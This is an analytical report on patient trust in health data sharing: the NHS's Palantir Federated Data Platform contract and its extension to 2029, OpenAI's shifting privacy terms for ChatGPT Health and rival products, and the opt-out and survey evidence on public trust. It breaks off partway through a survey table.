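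Strictly speaking, the contract had no break clause. Ben Coleman, a member of the health committee, pointed out at the hearing that it would end in March 2027 unless ministers chose to extend it, and Gill agreed. If NHS England was not extending the contract, it had to give Palantir 90 days' notice, by December 2026. A government that lets a contract expire usually has less to justify to the supplier than one that cancels early. *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir's role in the NHS*, a commentary in Digital Health, suggested that NHS England had praised the platform so much that ending the contract might invite a legal challenge, but that risk looks smaller if, as Coleman said, the contract would end unless extended.

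Ministers had begun a full review of the contract by 9 June, according to Reuters' *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). In October they replied to the Science and Technology Committee without saying whether they would leave the contract, and the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, repeated the call to do so (Science and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

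### How good is the evidence of benefits?

Gill's main defence was that the platform was helping patients. She told the health committee that it had helped 100,000 patients to have procedures, that 139 trusts were using it, and that 170 had signed up. A previous minister had said it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time.

Most of these claims come from comparing hospitals before and after they adopted the platform. In a note on its methods quoted by the campaign group Foxglove, NHS England acknowledged that its comparison of operating theatres did not control for any other factors and that it "cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". Foxglove says this caveat does not appear in copies of the page from early 2026. Hospitals were recovering from the pandemic over the same period, and many would have performed more operations anyway.

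A waiting list can shrink without the remaining patients being treated any sooner. Hennessy told MPs that the platform makes it easy to find people on the list who have died, been treated elsewhere or no longer need treatment. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a week and has 10,000 names on its list, 1,000 of them out of date. Removing those 1,000 shortens the list by 10%, but the hospital still needs 45 weeks to treat the other 9,000. Those patients are treated sooner only if the outdated entries had been taking up appointments.

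The results also vary widely between hospitals. A third of the trusts using the platform's tools were performing fewer operations than before, according to Foxglove's analysis. MPs at the hearing disagreed about a *Financial Times* figure of 84% for Chelsea and Westminster hospital. Andrew George took it as the fall in the hospital's outpatient waiting list, and Coleman took it as the hospital's share of the national benefit. If Coleman was right, most of the platform's benefit came from one hospital, which was one of the two Gill had visited. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported that by August NHS England had new figures showing delays cut by as much as 28%, though this was the best result rather than the typical one.

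Uptake is no better as a measure. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told the committee that the number of trusts signing up showed whether they wanted the platform, but NHS planning guidance in October 2025 had told trusts that they "should" sign. Bhayat confirmed the wording but said it was not a mandate and that trusts with better local tools could keep them. The government body that monitors major projects has rated the platform "green", which indicates that the programme is on track but not that patients are better off.

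Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, gave a fair summary at the hearing: "I don't think we know yet." Hospitals with poor systems probably do benefit, as Hennessy, who is not enthusiastic about the platform, accepted. NHS England only commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College in February 2026, nearly two years after the contract began.

### What people distrust

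Critics of the platform have several complaints, and fixing one would do little to fix the others. The inaccurate assessment is NHS England's fault. Replacing Palantir with a British firm would not have prevented it, because the new firm's engineers would also have needed access and the same officials would have described that access.

Another worry is that the limits on what data the platform holds will be loosened. When ministers announced the contract in 2023, they told MPs that "GP data will not be part of the national platform". *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026), written for Foxglove, reports that in February 2026 a senior Palantir executive sent Zubir Ahmed, then the responsible minister, a briefing note by WhatsApp arguing for joining GP and hospital data. The note acknowledged that "the politics is not straightforward" because of the earlier promise,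 and advised the minister to explain any change early. A supplier may properly propose a bigger product, and the advice to be open was sound. But as a data processor, Palantir should leave decisions about purposes to the NHS, and here it was privately urging a minister to widen them. It did so when GPs had just seen records they gave for Covid research used to train Foresight.

Patients also cannot opt out. In June Byrne said the national data opt-out did not apply because the platform was used only to support care. In July she removed that passage, saying it was outside the scope of her statement and might have caused confusion. The claim was open to question, since NHS England also uses the national version for planning. There is a good practical reason not to allow opt-outs from the hospital tools, because staff cannot run an operating list with patients missing from it, but that reason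 does not apply to planning. Greater Manchester's ICB has its own system, which includes GP data and respects opt-outs. Hennessy told MPs that his colleagues had spent a long time earning public support for it before connecting the GP records.

Palantir itself is the third source of distrust. The science committee saw a "clear mismatch with UK values" in Palantir's work for the American military and immigration services, co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the NHS and the company's "explicitly political manifesto", in passages quoted by the Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*. Foxglove also cites the firm's support for the Israeli military in Gaza. Some of the resistance comes from inside the health service, where data analysts launched an open letter against the platform in May, according to openDemocracy's *We're NHS analysts organising together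 against Palantir. Here's why* (2026).

Louis Mosley, the executive vice-chair who runs Palantir's British business, urged the government not to give in to "ideologically motivated campaigners", according to a *Guardian* article republished in Salisbury CND's *MP rejects Palantir's claims*. This describes some of his critics fairly. Foxglove would object to Palantir even if every document were accurate and every benefit proven, and Byrne acknowledged that the subject had always been partly political. But the weak evidence for the benefits and the faulty assessment are matters of fact, and both committees that opposed the contract were cross-party.

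Layla Moran, who chairs the health committee, asked Gill whether unease about the supplier should be weighed alongside the platform's results and the terms of the contract. Gill replied that the NHS could not choose suppliers according to "political preference or opinion", and had to consider evidence, capability, value for money and the law. Moran had the stronger argument, because a supplier's reputation can affect its value for money. Officials had reportedly warned a previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to extend the platform and to include GP data locally. Stanciuc reported that by September Gill's successor, James Frith, was telling MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving patients to opt out of data sharing. If that is right, the NHS is already losing data unrelated to the platform because of its choice of supplier.

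### The extension to 2029

On 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years, to March 2029, and then replace it. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*. The new tender will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology. Foreign firms can bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain.

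Marsden (2026) reported in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that the government's review had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive". Thompson had told MPs in June that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while a new one caught up, and that changing suppliers could take between one and three years. Bhayat said the original procurement had taken more than 15 months. By November, with a few months left on the contract, there was no realistic prospect of another firm taking over by March.

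Foxglove argued that ministers could have let the contract expire and switched during the support period that followed, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends (Hegarty, 2026, *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*). This is a strong objection to the claim that leaving was impractical. But Palantir would have been running the platform in 2028 under either plan. The main difference is how firmly ministers are bound. Under Foxglove's plan the contract would already have ended, whereas the government's plan depends on a later minister keeping Frith's word. Foxglove also reported that Palantir's chief lobbyist had already written to MPs about using the two years to position the company for future contracts (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

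The timetable is also tight. Frith expects the tender to open in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it opens in July, ministers will choose a supplier around January 2029, two months before the extension runs out. If it opens in December, they will choose in about June, after the contract has ended. Hospitals must then move to the new system, and Thompson said nobody could plan that move in detail before knowing the winner. The contract still has two one-year extension options and 24 months of exit support, so Palantir may well be running parts of the platform after March 2029 even if it loses. Imperial's final report is also due in 2029, so ministers will have to design the tender, and may have to pick the winner, before they know how much good the platform has done.

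## Medical records given directly to chatbots

In every partnership described so far, a health body chose the company. Since January 2026, American patients have been able to choose one themselves by connecting their hospital records to a chatbot. OpenAI launched the first such service, ChatGPT Health, and four rivals followed within about ten weeks.

Patients who give their medical records to a chatbot know which company has them, unlike the Royal Free's patients, but they have no control over what the company later does with the records. At launch, OpenAI prominently promised to keep health information apart from other chats and not to train its main models on health conversations. It had dropped the first promise for new users by the end of July and narrowed the second by late November.

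### How a record gets into ChatGPT

To share their medical records with ChatGPT, patients open its Health section, find their hospital or clinic and sign in to its patient portal. The records travel through b.well, an American company that runs connections to healthcare providers. b.well (2026) calls this "consumer-mediated" access, meaning the patient authorises the transfer. The connection can bring in anything in the file, including test results, visit summaries and clinical history. Patients can also connect Apple Health, which collects data from phones and fitness trackers. ChatGPT uses this data to answer questions such as how a patient's cholesterol has changed.

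OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and opened it to a small group from a waiting list. OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and only patients in the United States could connect medical records. Health had separate storage and "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user for later conversations. It could draw on a person's ordinary chats, but OpenAI wrote that health information would "never flow back" into them. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on conversations in Health. If a user asked a health question elsewhere in ChatGPT, the chatbot would suggest moving to Health for the extra protection.

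### How the promises changed

On 23 July OpenAI began offering the service to all adult users in the United States on its free and individual paid plans. The company also ended the separate space (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside that space. Someone looking for a recipe, for example, might want ChatGPT to remember an allergy without opening a special section first. ChatGPT could now use connected records in any conversation, but would ask permission by default.

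This was a reasonable response to how people used the product, though it removed a protection that OpenAI had advertised six months earlier. Early users' old conversations stayed in a project with the original separation. OpenAI also rewrote its promise on training. It would not train its foundation models on connected records or any conversation that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". But the user's ordinary setting now applied to health conversations that did not use connected records, which the January promise had covered if they took place inside the Health space.

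OpenAI then changed the permission rule. According to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, connections made since September follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user switches to "Always ask" or "Allow read actions". Under the default, ChatGPT can presumably read a newly connected record without asking each time, although OpenAI may still require confirmation before ChatGPT sends health information elsewhere.

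The training promise was still on that help page in early November. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, contains a narrower promise. OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves, but conversations that refer to them, and content derived from the records, "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings".

The distinction between a connected record and ChatGPT's reply matters because a useful reply repeats what is in the record. For example, a patient might connect a file containing a diagnosis of kidney disease and a high potassium result, then ask whether a new diet is safe. OpenAI will not train on the file, but ChatGPT's reply will probably mention the disease and quote the result, and OpenAI may train on that reply if the patient's settings allow it.

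Most people's settings probably allow OpenAI to train on their conversations. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) explains that consumer ChatGPT uses conversations for training unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Users can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal, but neither method applies to data the company has already used. Some users have reported finding the setting turned back on, while OpenAI maintains that it respects their choice. A patient who connected records in July because of the promise, and has never looked at the settings, may now be supplying training data.

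| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use the records | Only in the Health space | Any conversation | Any conversation |
| Permission | Patient connects the records | ChatGPT asks before using them, by default | Follows the general plugin setting for new connections |
| Training on synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the setting | Possible, depending on the setting |

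OpenAI said the November change was meant to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". That is plausible, since conversations about real records are probably among the best material for that. OpenAI had also said in January that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. But it knew in July that such conversations would be valuable and still promised not to use them.

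OpenAI's position on advertising has become less clear too. In July it promised not to use the records or conversations about them to target ads. In its November notice, it made that promise only for synced data. OpenAI has not announced that it will use health conversations for advertising, but a patient reading the notice cannot tell whether the July promise still holds.

OpenAI's promise not to train on such conversations, whatever the user's setting, lasted less than four months, a shorter time than DeepMind's assurance that patient data would stay separate from Google's products. Unlike the Royal Free and DeepMind, OpenAI published its new terms itself, with a date, so nobody needed a freedom of information request to find them. Faisal (2026) reported the change in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, a story about a wider launch that also let Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant, use connected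 health data for reminders and suggestions. Publishing the change was honest, but O'Neill's test also requires reliability, and anyone deciding whether to connect records now has reason to doubt the next promise.

### What the rivals promise

In March 2026, Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five products that connect medical records to a chatbot. *The Health AI Agent Rush* (Christakis, 2026) found that they had converged on much the same design. Each also connected to wellness apps, kept health data separate from ordinary chats, and came with a promise not to train on it. Christakis's shorter article of the same name for IAPP, the privacy profession's association, also describes the differences between the products.

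| Product | Launch in 2026 | Training promise | Published retention period | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Health | 7 January | No training of foundation models | None | A platform that carries advertising |
| Anthropic, Claude for Healthcare | 11 January | No training on health data | None | Paid subscriptions |
| Amazon, Health AI | 22 January | No training on health data, except "abstracted patterns" without direct identifiers | None | Its One Medical clinics and its pharmacy |
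| Microsoft, Copilot Health | 12 March | No training on health data | None | Not described |
| Perplexity, Perplexity Health | 19 March | No training on health data | Partial | Paid subscriptions |

The table describes the terms in March, and OpenAI's have since changed. Christakis warned that "not used to train our foundation models" was a narrow promise. It leaves a company free to use the data for product analytics, quality checks or statistical research, and Amazon described learning from patterns in the data. He also asked whether commitments made while companies were winning users' trust would survive once the companies needed to make money. OpenAI's change of terms partly answered that question within eight months.

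Christakis found that four of the five companies described limits on staff access to the data vaguely or not at all. All five encrypted data in storage and in transit, which protects against thieves, but the companies could still read the conversations. None had published a detailed security design or submitted to independent verification. Data could also leak from the intermediaries that fetch the records.

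Deleting a medical record from ChatGPT takes several steps. When a patient disconnects a hospital account, syncing stops and OpenAI deletes the synced records from its systems within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already quoted in a conversation stays until the patient deletes that conversation, and the patient also has to delete any memories formed from health conversations. A patient who only disconnects the hospital may therefore leave behind a good summary of the record.

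Christakis also worried that patients would become locked in, because none of the products lets them move their data to a rival. Lock-in is less serious for the medical records, which the hospital still holds and the patient can connect elsewhere, but the history of conversations about those records is harder to replace.

### What changes when a record leaves the hospital

HIPAA still requires the hospital to protect its own copy of the record, but does not cover the copy that the patient sends to OpenAI. Christakis concluded that HIPAA covers none of the five products. Amazon's product is the least obvious case, since its One Medical clinics treat patients.

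OpenAI used to be clearer about whether HIPAA covers ChatGPT Health. *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for the first version, stated that HIPAA "does not apply to consumer health products like ChatGPT Health". On the page for the later version, OpenAI answers a question about HIPAA by saying that Health is not for clinical use and "does not offer a Business Associate Agreement". A lawyer would draw the same conclusion from both, but a patient who has never heard of a business associate would learn much more from the first.

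Once HIPAA no longer applies, the company's own terms mostly determine how it can use and share the records. Under OpenAI's notice, the company does not sell personal data, and its suppliers may use the data only to carry out their duties to it. It may disclose data in a business transaction, to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The business transaction provision is reminiscent of the case of the genetic testing company 23andMe, whose customers learned during its bankruptcy that their genetic data was up for sale.

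The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) describes FTC orders against three health companies, BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral. The FTC had accused BetterHelp and GoodRx of sharing health information with advertising platforms after telling users it would stay private.

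A company that changes a promise is harder to pursue legally than one that breaks it. The FTC did bring a case over a changed promise in 2004, against Gateway Learning, which had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. On that precedent, OpenAI would face less legal risk training on conversations held after 19 November than on those held under the July promise. OpenAI's notice does not specify whether the new rule covers the older conversations.

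Some states add privacy protections. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information may count as consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada. Washington's law lets people demand deletion and sue over violations, neither of which HIPAA allows. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* argues that consumer privacy rights therefore extend where HIPAA does not. This argument is sound for Washington, but not for states without such a law.

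### The version sold to hospitals

OpenAI announced a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, the day after ChatGPT Health. It sells this product to hospitals and other organisations bound by HIPAA, and will sign a business associate agreement for it. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, published in November, introduced agents that can operate a computer and carry work across a hospital's systems. The two product names are easy to confuse, and a patient could reasonably assume that ChatGPT Health, the consumer product, carries the same legal protection.

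The difference between records supplied by hospitals and records supplied by patients is clearest when OpenAI wants to use the data in a new way. As a hospital's business associate, OpenAI would need the hospital's agreement. For the consumer product, it can publish a new notice, and it says only that it "may" email or notify users if the change is material. When Google took over DeepMind's contracts, Yeovil's hospital trust could refuse. An individual patient can also leave, but has no bargaining power and must first notice that the terms have changed.

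Patients get a stronger contract when a hospital shares their records with a company, but they have a real choice of company only when they give the records to a chatbot themselves. Ascension's patients had HIPAA's protection and still learned about Google's access to their records from a newspaper. Under HIPAA, a hospital may also let its contractor remove names from records and train on the result without asking the patients.

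### How free and informed the choice is

Supporters of these services base their case on patients' right to their own records. Few people object to patients reading their test results, and it would be odd to let them show the results to a friend or a personal trainer but not to a chatbot. OpenAI's July announcement quotes Blake, a user with several overlapping conditions who used ChatGPT to turn scattered notes into a timeline for a physical therapist. People in his position have a good reason to accept some risk to their privacy.

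Patients' choice to share their records with a chatbot is less free and less informed than it may seem. ChatGPT may suggest connecting a hospital account in the middle of a conversation, when the patient is looking for an answer rather than comparing privacy terms. Patients can also add their family's medical history, which includes information about relatives who have not agreed to share it. b.well's own standard is that consumers should understand what data an app will access, who will see it, how the company will use it and for how long. Patients who connected their records in July could not have known how OpenAI would use their conversations by November, because the company had told them something different.

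In January, EPIC's lawyer, Sara Geoghegan, warned that OpenAI could change its terms whenever it liked. In the same news report, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it was crucial to keep the separation from other chats "airtight" as the company moved into advertising. OpenAI has since removed the separation and loosened the terms. Neither critic alleged that the company had misused anyone's records.

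Crawford also asked how OpenAI would respond to police requests for health data and whether it would tell the user. He was particularly concerned about people sharing reproductive health information. The November notice allows disclosure to meet a legal obligation but does not describe how OpenAI assesses such requests. Courts can also demand conversations, and Christakis points out that a judge has already ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case that had nothing to do with the users who wrote them.

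### Whether the answers get better

The strongest practical argument for connecting records is that advice can be dangerous if it ignores a patient's medicines, allergies or existing illnesses. Christakis, who is critical of the companies' terms, accepts this. He also cites the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of doctors, in which 68% were comfortable with patients using AI for questions about medication and 64% for general health questions. However, 49% opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results and 46% opposed its use for radiology results, both of which a connected record may contain.

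There is some evidence that chatbots give weak health advice. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes research in which people often failed to give a chatbot enough information for a diagnosis, and small changes in wording often led to very different advice. Connecting a medical record might fix part of this problem by giving ChatGPT details the patient forgot to mention, such as a prescription, but the record would not include a pain that started that morning.

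Another study found uneven safeguards in high-risk medical situations, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. OpenAI fairly objected that the researchers had judged single answers to fixed scenarios, whereas the product relies on a conversation that adds context. OpenAI has newer models and reports that every version of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on its own test of difficult health tasks, which it developed with doctors. The July announcement does not compare answers given with a patient's records to answers given without them, the comparison that would matter most to patients deciding whether to hand over their records.

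A patient can also get much of the benefit without connecting their medical records. Typing in two medicines and an allergy may be enough for a question about a new prescription. The full record helps more with long or complicated histories such as Blake's, but sharing it exposes much more if something goes wrong.

### Notice without enforcement

Patients who connect their own records to a chatbot avoid the failures that caused the earlier scandals. They learn the company's name before the transfer, can refuse without affecting their treatment, and can disconnect later. Patients of the Royal Free and I-MED could do none of these things.

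Outside checks are weaker than they were for DeepMind, which at least had a review panel. In March Christakis wrote that the new health products had not yet received serious scrutiny from academics or regulators. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that a man is suing OpenAI over allegedly bad medical advice, but his complaint does not concern the handling of records. The FTC's earlier cases show that a regulator can act when a company shares health data it promised to protect, but those cases depended on somebody discovering the sharing. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether it trained on a particular conversation, and medConfidential had the same difficulty with DeepMind.

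Christakis has proposed Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled setting for sensitive conversations. It would rule out training and advertising, strictly limit storage and staff access, and use encryption to restrict what the company itself can read. He argues that companies could offer it in Europe without facing the same regulatory hurdles, because it needs no connection to medical records. It would also protect people who type that they are frightened about a lump but connect no records. In January these people could get some of that protection by moving to the Health space, but OpenAI's July promise did not cover them.

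OpenAI's own figures support his account of the problem but cast doubt on his solution. If more than 70% of health conversations happened outside a dedicated space, many people would probably not switch on Sealed Mode either. The rule OpenAI adopted in July dealt with this better because it applied automatically to any conversation that used a patient's records, wherever it took place and whatever the patient's settings. Extending it to every conversation about health would have covered the frightened patient too, though ChatGPT would have had to recognise such conversations reliably. In November OpenAI instead left the decision to a general setting that is on by default.

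## How trust has been measured: surveys and opt-outs

Most patients cannot choose which company handles their hospital's records, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they trust it. England's national data opt-out is a partial exception. Opting out does not affect a patient's treatment, and the NHS publishes how many people have done it. If a scandal badly damaged trust in how the NHS shares data, that number ought to rise.

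Frith, a health minister, cited opt-out figures from three episodes in an August 2026 letter to the Health and Social Care Committee (*Correspondence from Minister Frith*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, Frith told MPs that a scheme to collect GP records in 2021 had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5%. About 20,000 people opted out when the government announced the Federated Data Platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more did so in the four months before the letter.

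England has about 57 million people, so 60,000 is about 0.1% of the population. By Frith's percentages, more than 2 million people opted out in 2021. The contrast is real, but official statistics show that the letter's starting point was wrong.

### The GP data scheme of 2021

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, which then looked after national health data in England, launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It planned to copy coded GP records into a central database, with pseudonyms in place of names, and to include everyone who did not opt out. Campaigners complained that NHS Digital had explained too little, and they urged people to opt out before the 23 June deadline. Some GPs advised all their patients to do so.

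Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. The rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% of people registered with a GP, and reached 5.39% by 1 November, for a total of about 1.6 million new opt-outs. This is fewer than Frith's percentages imply, because nearly 3% had already opted out before the scheme began. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) traces much of that starting level to care.data, the earlier attempt to collect GP records. By May 2016, about 1.2 million people, or 2.2%, had registered an older version of the opt-out.

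Even with the correction, people opted out about 90 times as fast in June 2021 as in an average month of the 2026 episode. NHS Digital postponed the 2021 scheme and promised to redesign it.

Opt-out rates rose most among working-age people. The rate more than doubled among people in their forties, to 6.04%, but rose only from 2.53% to 2.77% among people aged 90 and over. Women opted out more than men. Local rates at the end of June ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation.

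Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, investigated why people had opted out. They surveyed 184 patients, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants, some of whom had not opted out. One participant said that the scheme had arrived "like a thief coming into the house". Others feared creeping privatisation of the NHS and objected to anyone profiting from their records. Most were happy to share data for research that helped the NHS if they had some control and could see the benefit. The researchers recruited through social media and a patients' newsletter, and acknowledged that their focus groups leaned towards people who already knew a lot about health care. The study is therefore a poor guide to how common each reason was, though it is a good guide to what the reasons were.

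The NHS, not an AI developer, ran the 2021 scheme, so the largest measured withdrawal of English patients from data sharing is weak evidence about trust in AI developers. The objections to profit would apply to them too, however.

### How many opt-outs did Palantir cause?

Frith attributed the 2026 rise to mistrust of Palantir and increased media interest, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, the opt-out rate was 5.40% in November 2024, almost exactly what it had been three years earlier, so the award of the contract to Palantir in November 2023 had no visible effect on it. By 31 May 2026 the rate was 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. If the rise was spread evenly over those eighteen months, opt-outs grew by about 7,000 people a month, or 28,000 in four months.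 On that estimate, nearly half of the 60,000 might have opted out without the Palantir stories. The true background figure is probably lower, because the May rate already includes the first weeks of the coverage.

Opt-outs also rise when people believe something untrue. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2021* (2021) suggests that social media posts containing false information about the opt-out may explain an increase in September and October 2020. Opt-outs rose by a net 71,955 over the eleven months that included this increase, so the false posts may have added nearly as many opt-outs as the 2026 rise.

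Far fewer people opted out over Palantir than had told pollsters they would. In Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026), an MP cites a YouGov poll, run with the campaign group Foxglove before NHS England awarded the contract, in which almost half of adults said they would opt out if Palantir won. When it did win, about one person in 2,850 opted out. Foxglove opposes Palantir, and naming a controversial company in a question encourages strong answers. But the same gap appears when pollsters describe the present NHS data rules neutrally. medConfidential reports that close to 50% of people in those polls say they would opt out.

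In September 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform. These objections are a more specific measure than opt-outs, which don't identify the system a patient dislikes. But campaigners organised the objections, so the total also depends on how many people they reached and how easy they made the form.

### What opt-outs cannot show

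The NHS does not publish people's reasons for opting out, and those reasons may be unrelated to what the opt-out does. The opt-out does not apply to the Federated Data Platform, so anyone who opted out to keep their hospital record away from Palantir did not achieve this. The government confirmed the exclusion in February 2026 in a reply to a petition, reproduced on repetition.me.

Many people probably chose the wrong opt-out in 2021. As medConfidential points out, they needed the type 1 opt-out to keep their records out of that year's GP data scheme, but NHS England's predecessor publicised the national one. The national opt-out rate roughly doubled, while the type 1 rate rose only from 2.59% in 2016 to 3.3%.

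The opt-out count is also a running total. An opt-out stays in force until the patient changes it, even after death, so the figure still includes people who objected to care.data in 2014 and may no longer think about it. Even if trust returns, the figure will not fall unless people opt back in.

Many people do not know whether they have opted out. In Understanding Patient Data's poll of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 27% thought that they had opted out, 36% did not know that they could, and 21% were unsure. The 27% figure is nearly five times the official rate. The two are not strictly comparable, because the official rate covers only England and includes children, but these differences cannot explain so large a gap. Women in the poll were less likely than men to report opting out, whereas the official data show the opposite. Redhead and colleagues found the same confusion when they recruited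 their focus groups, as some volunteers had tried to opt out and failed.

The gap between reported and official opt-out rates weakens one of the tracker's findings. Of the respondents who said they had opted out, 64% were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52% of the whole sample. Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects "informed caution" and a wish for control rather than hostility. But if the official rate is roughly right, about four in five of these people had not opted out, and some of them may be confident because they wrongly believe they had.

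Frith warned that the NHS might not realise the benefits of its ten-year plan if patients stopped sharing data. Tazare and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical study of a rare cancer among 10 million adults. With everyone's records, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. If 5% opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%, and if 20% did, to 71%. At that rate, another 0.1% opting out makes no practical difference. The larger danger is bias, which arises if people with a particular illness opt out more often than others. Researchers cannot measure this bias because they cannot see the records of people who opted out. medConfidential says that nobody who has looked for damage has published evidence of any. That could mean there is little damage or that it is hard to find.

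### Whom people trust with their records

*The One-Way Mirror* (2016), an Ipsos MORI study of commercial access to health data, used sixteen workshops in September and October 2015 and interviews with 2,017 people across Great Britain. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, paid for the work. Ipsos' *Commercial access to health data* reports that a majority accepted companies using patient records if there was a clear public benefit and suitable safeguards. Digital Health's *Wellcome Trust issues new data sharing report* (2016) reports that people considered it unacceptable to share data with insurers and broadly unacceptable to share them with marketing firms, and that around 20% did not want their data shared under any circumstances.

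Interviews for Wellcome's study began on 30 November 2015, twelve days after the first Royal Free records went to DeepMind. Wellcome published the results the following March, a month before *New Scientist* published the agreement, so British people were wary of companies before they had heard of the deal.

The ranking of organisations looks much the same a decade later. In the May 2026 tracker, about half of respondents supported the NHS working with universities and other research organisations, 42% supported work with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. The NHS itself does better. *Trust and trade*, a commentary on selling health data, cites 2024 figures in which 72% to 83% of people trusted it to keep data secure. The gap between that range and the tracker's 52% doesn't show that trust fell over two years, because the questions differ.

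*Health data sharing in Germany* reports a similar ranking in a country that had neither care.data nor the Royal Free affair. About 57% of respondents would share their data for medical research with health insurers and 43% with public research institutes, but only 29% with private ones. 66% would not share with technology companies. Technology companies did badly in both countries, but British people rejected insurers while Germans preferred them, presumably because German insurers pay for most people's care.

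American surveys cover AI tools more often than whoever holds the data, and "trust" in a tool can mean trust in its accuracy or in its privacy. In a 2026 Gallup poll, reported in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about a third of adults trusted AI's health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. These answers reflect trust in accuracy. A person could trust ChatGPT's health answers but not its handling of personal data, or the reverse.

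### What makes sharing more acceptable

In the UK tracker, 89% of people were comfortable with the use of their own data, but 49% said it depended on the situation. The deciding factors are fairly consistent across studies.

- **Benefit.** People accept companies more readily when patients or the NHS gain. Redhead and colleagues' participants wanted profits to return to the health service.
- **Purpose.** Medical research does best and insurance and marketing worst in British studies. In the tracker, 45% supported using patient data for research, 43% for planning services and 35% for developing AI and digital tools.
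- **Safeguards.** Of those comfortable with data use, 44% worried about the wrong people getting access and 40% about security and cyber-attacks.
- **Information and control.** *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites research in which detailed information about use, storage and protection made people more willing to share. It also cites a survey in which 88% preferred to opt in and 12% to opt out.

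Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, made a similar list for the Federated Data Platform in 2023. According to HTN's *National Data Guardian focuses on assurance, value and transparency*, she added that the reason for involving a company must be clear and that the public benefit must outweigh the company's. She also asked NHS England to show "the likely (not simply hoped for) value" of the platform. That advice looks better now that the evidence of the platform's benefits has proved so weak.

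How much each condition matters is less certain. The best way to find out is an experiment that shows randomly chosen groups versions of the same deal that differ in one feature, such as the name of the company. The Wellcome workshops presented different scenarios, but participants discussed them together and knew what the organisers were comparing. Redhead and colleagues interviewed people who already had strong views. Such methods can show that benefit and safeguards matter to people, but not whether a better safeguard would make up for an unpopular company. Palantir's case suggests that it may not, since its contract forbids most of what people fear, yet MPs still cited public mistrust as a reason to drop the firm.

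*Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports an American survey by Ipsos for the publisher Wolters Kluwer that comes closer to varying a single condition. Patients were less willing to use AI for health care if it needed access to their personal data. Around 89% also wanted human oversight of AI's answers.

### People who worry and upload anyway

Americans' use of chatbots is a second test of behaviour, and in this case people can easily refuse. Three surveys from 2026 allow a comparison between what people say and what they do.

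| Survey | Sample | Had asked AI about health | Had handed over documents or records | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARP, February | 1,031 adults aged 50 and over | 41% of AI users | 11% of AI users had shared documents; 4% had connected records or wellness apps | 69% not comfortable sharing |
| KFF (2026), February–March | 1,343 adults | 32%, in the past year | 13% | 77% concerned about privacy |
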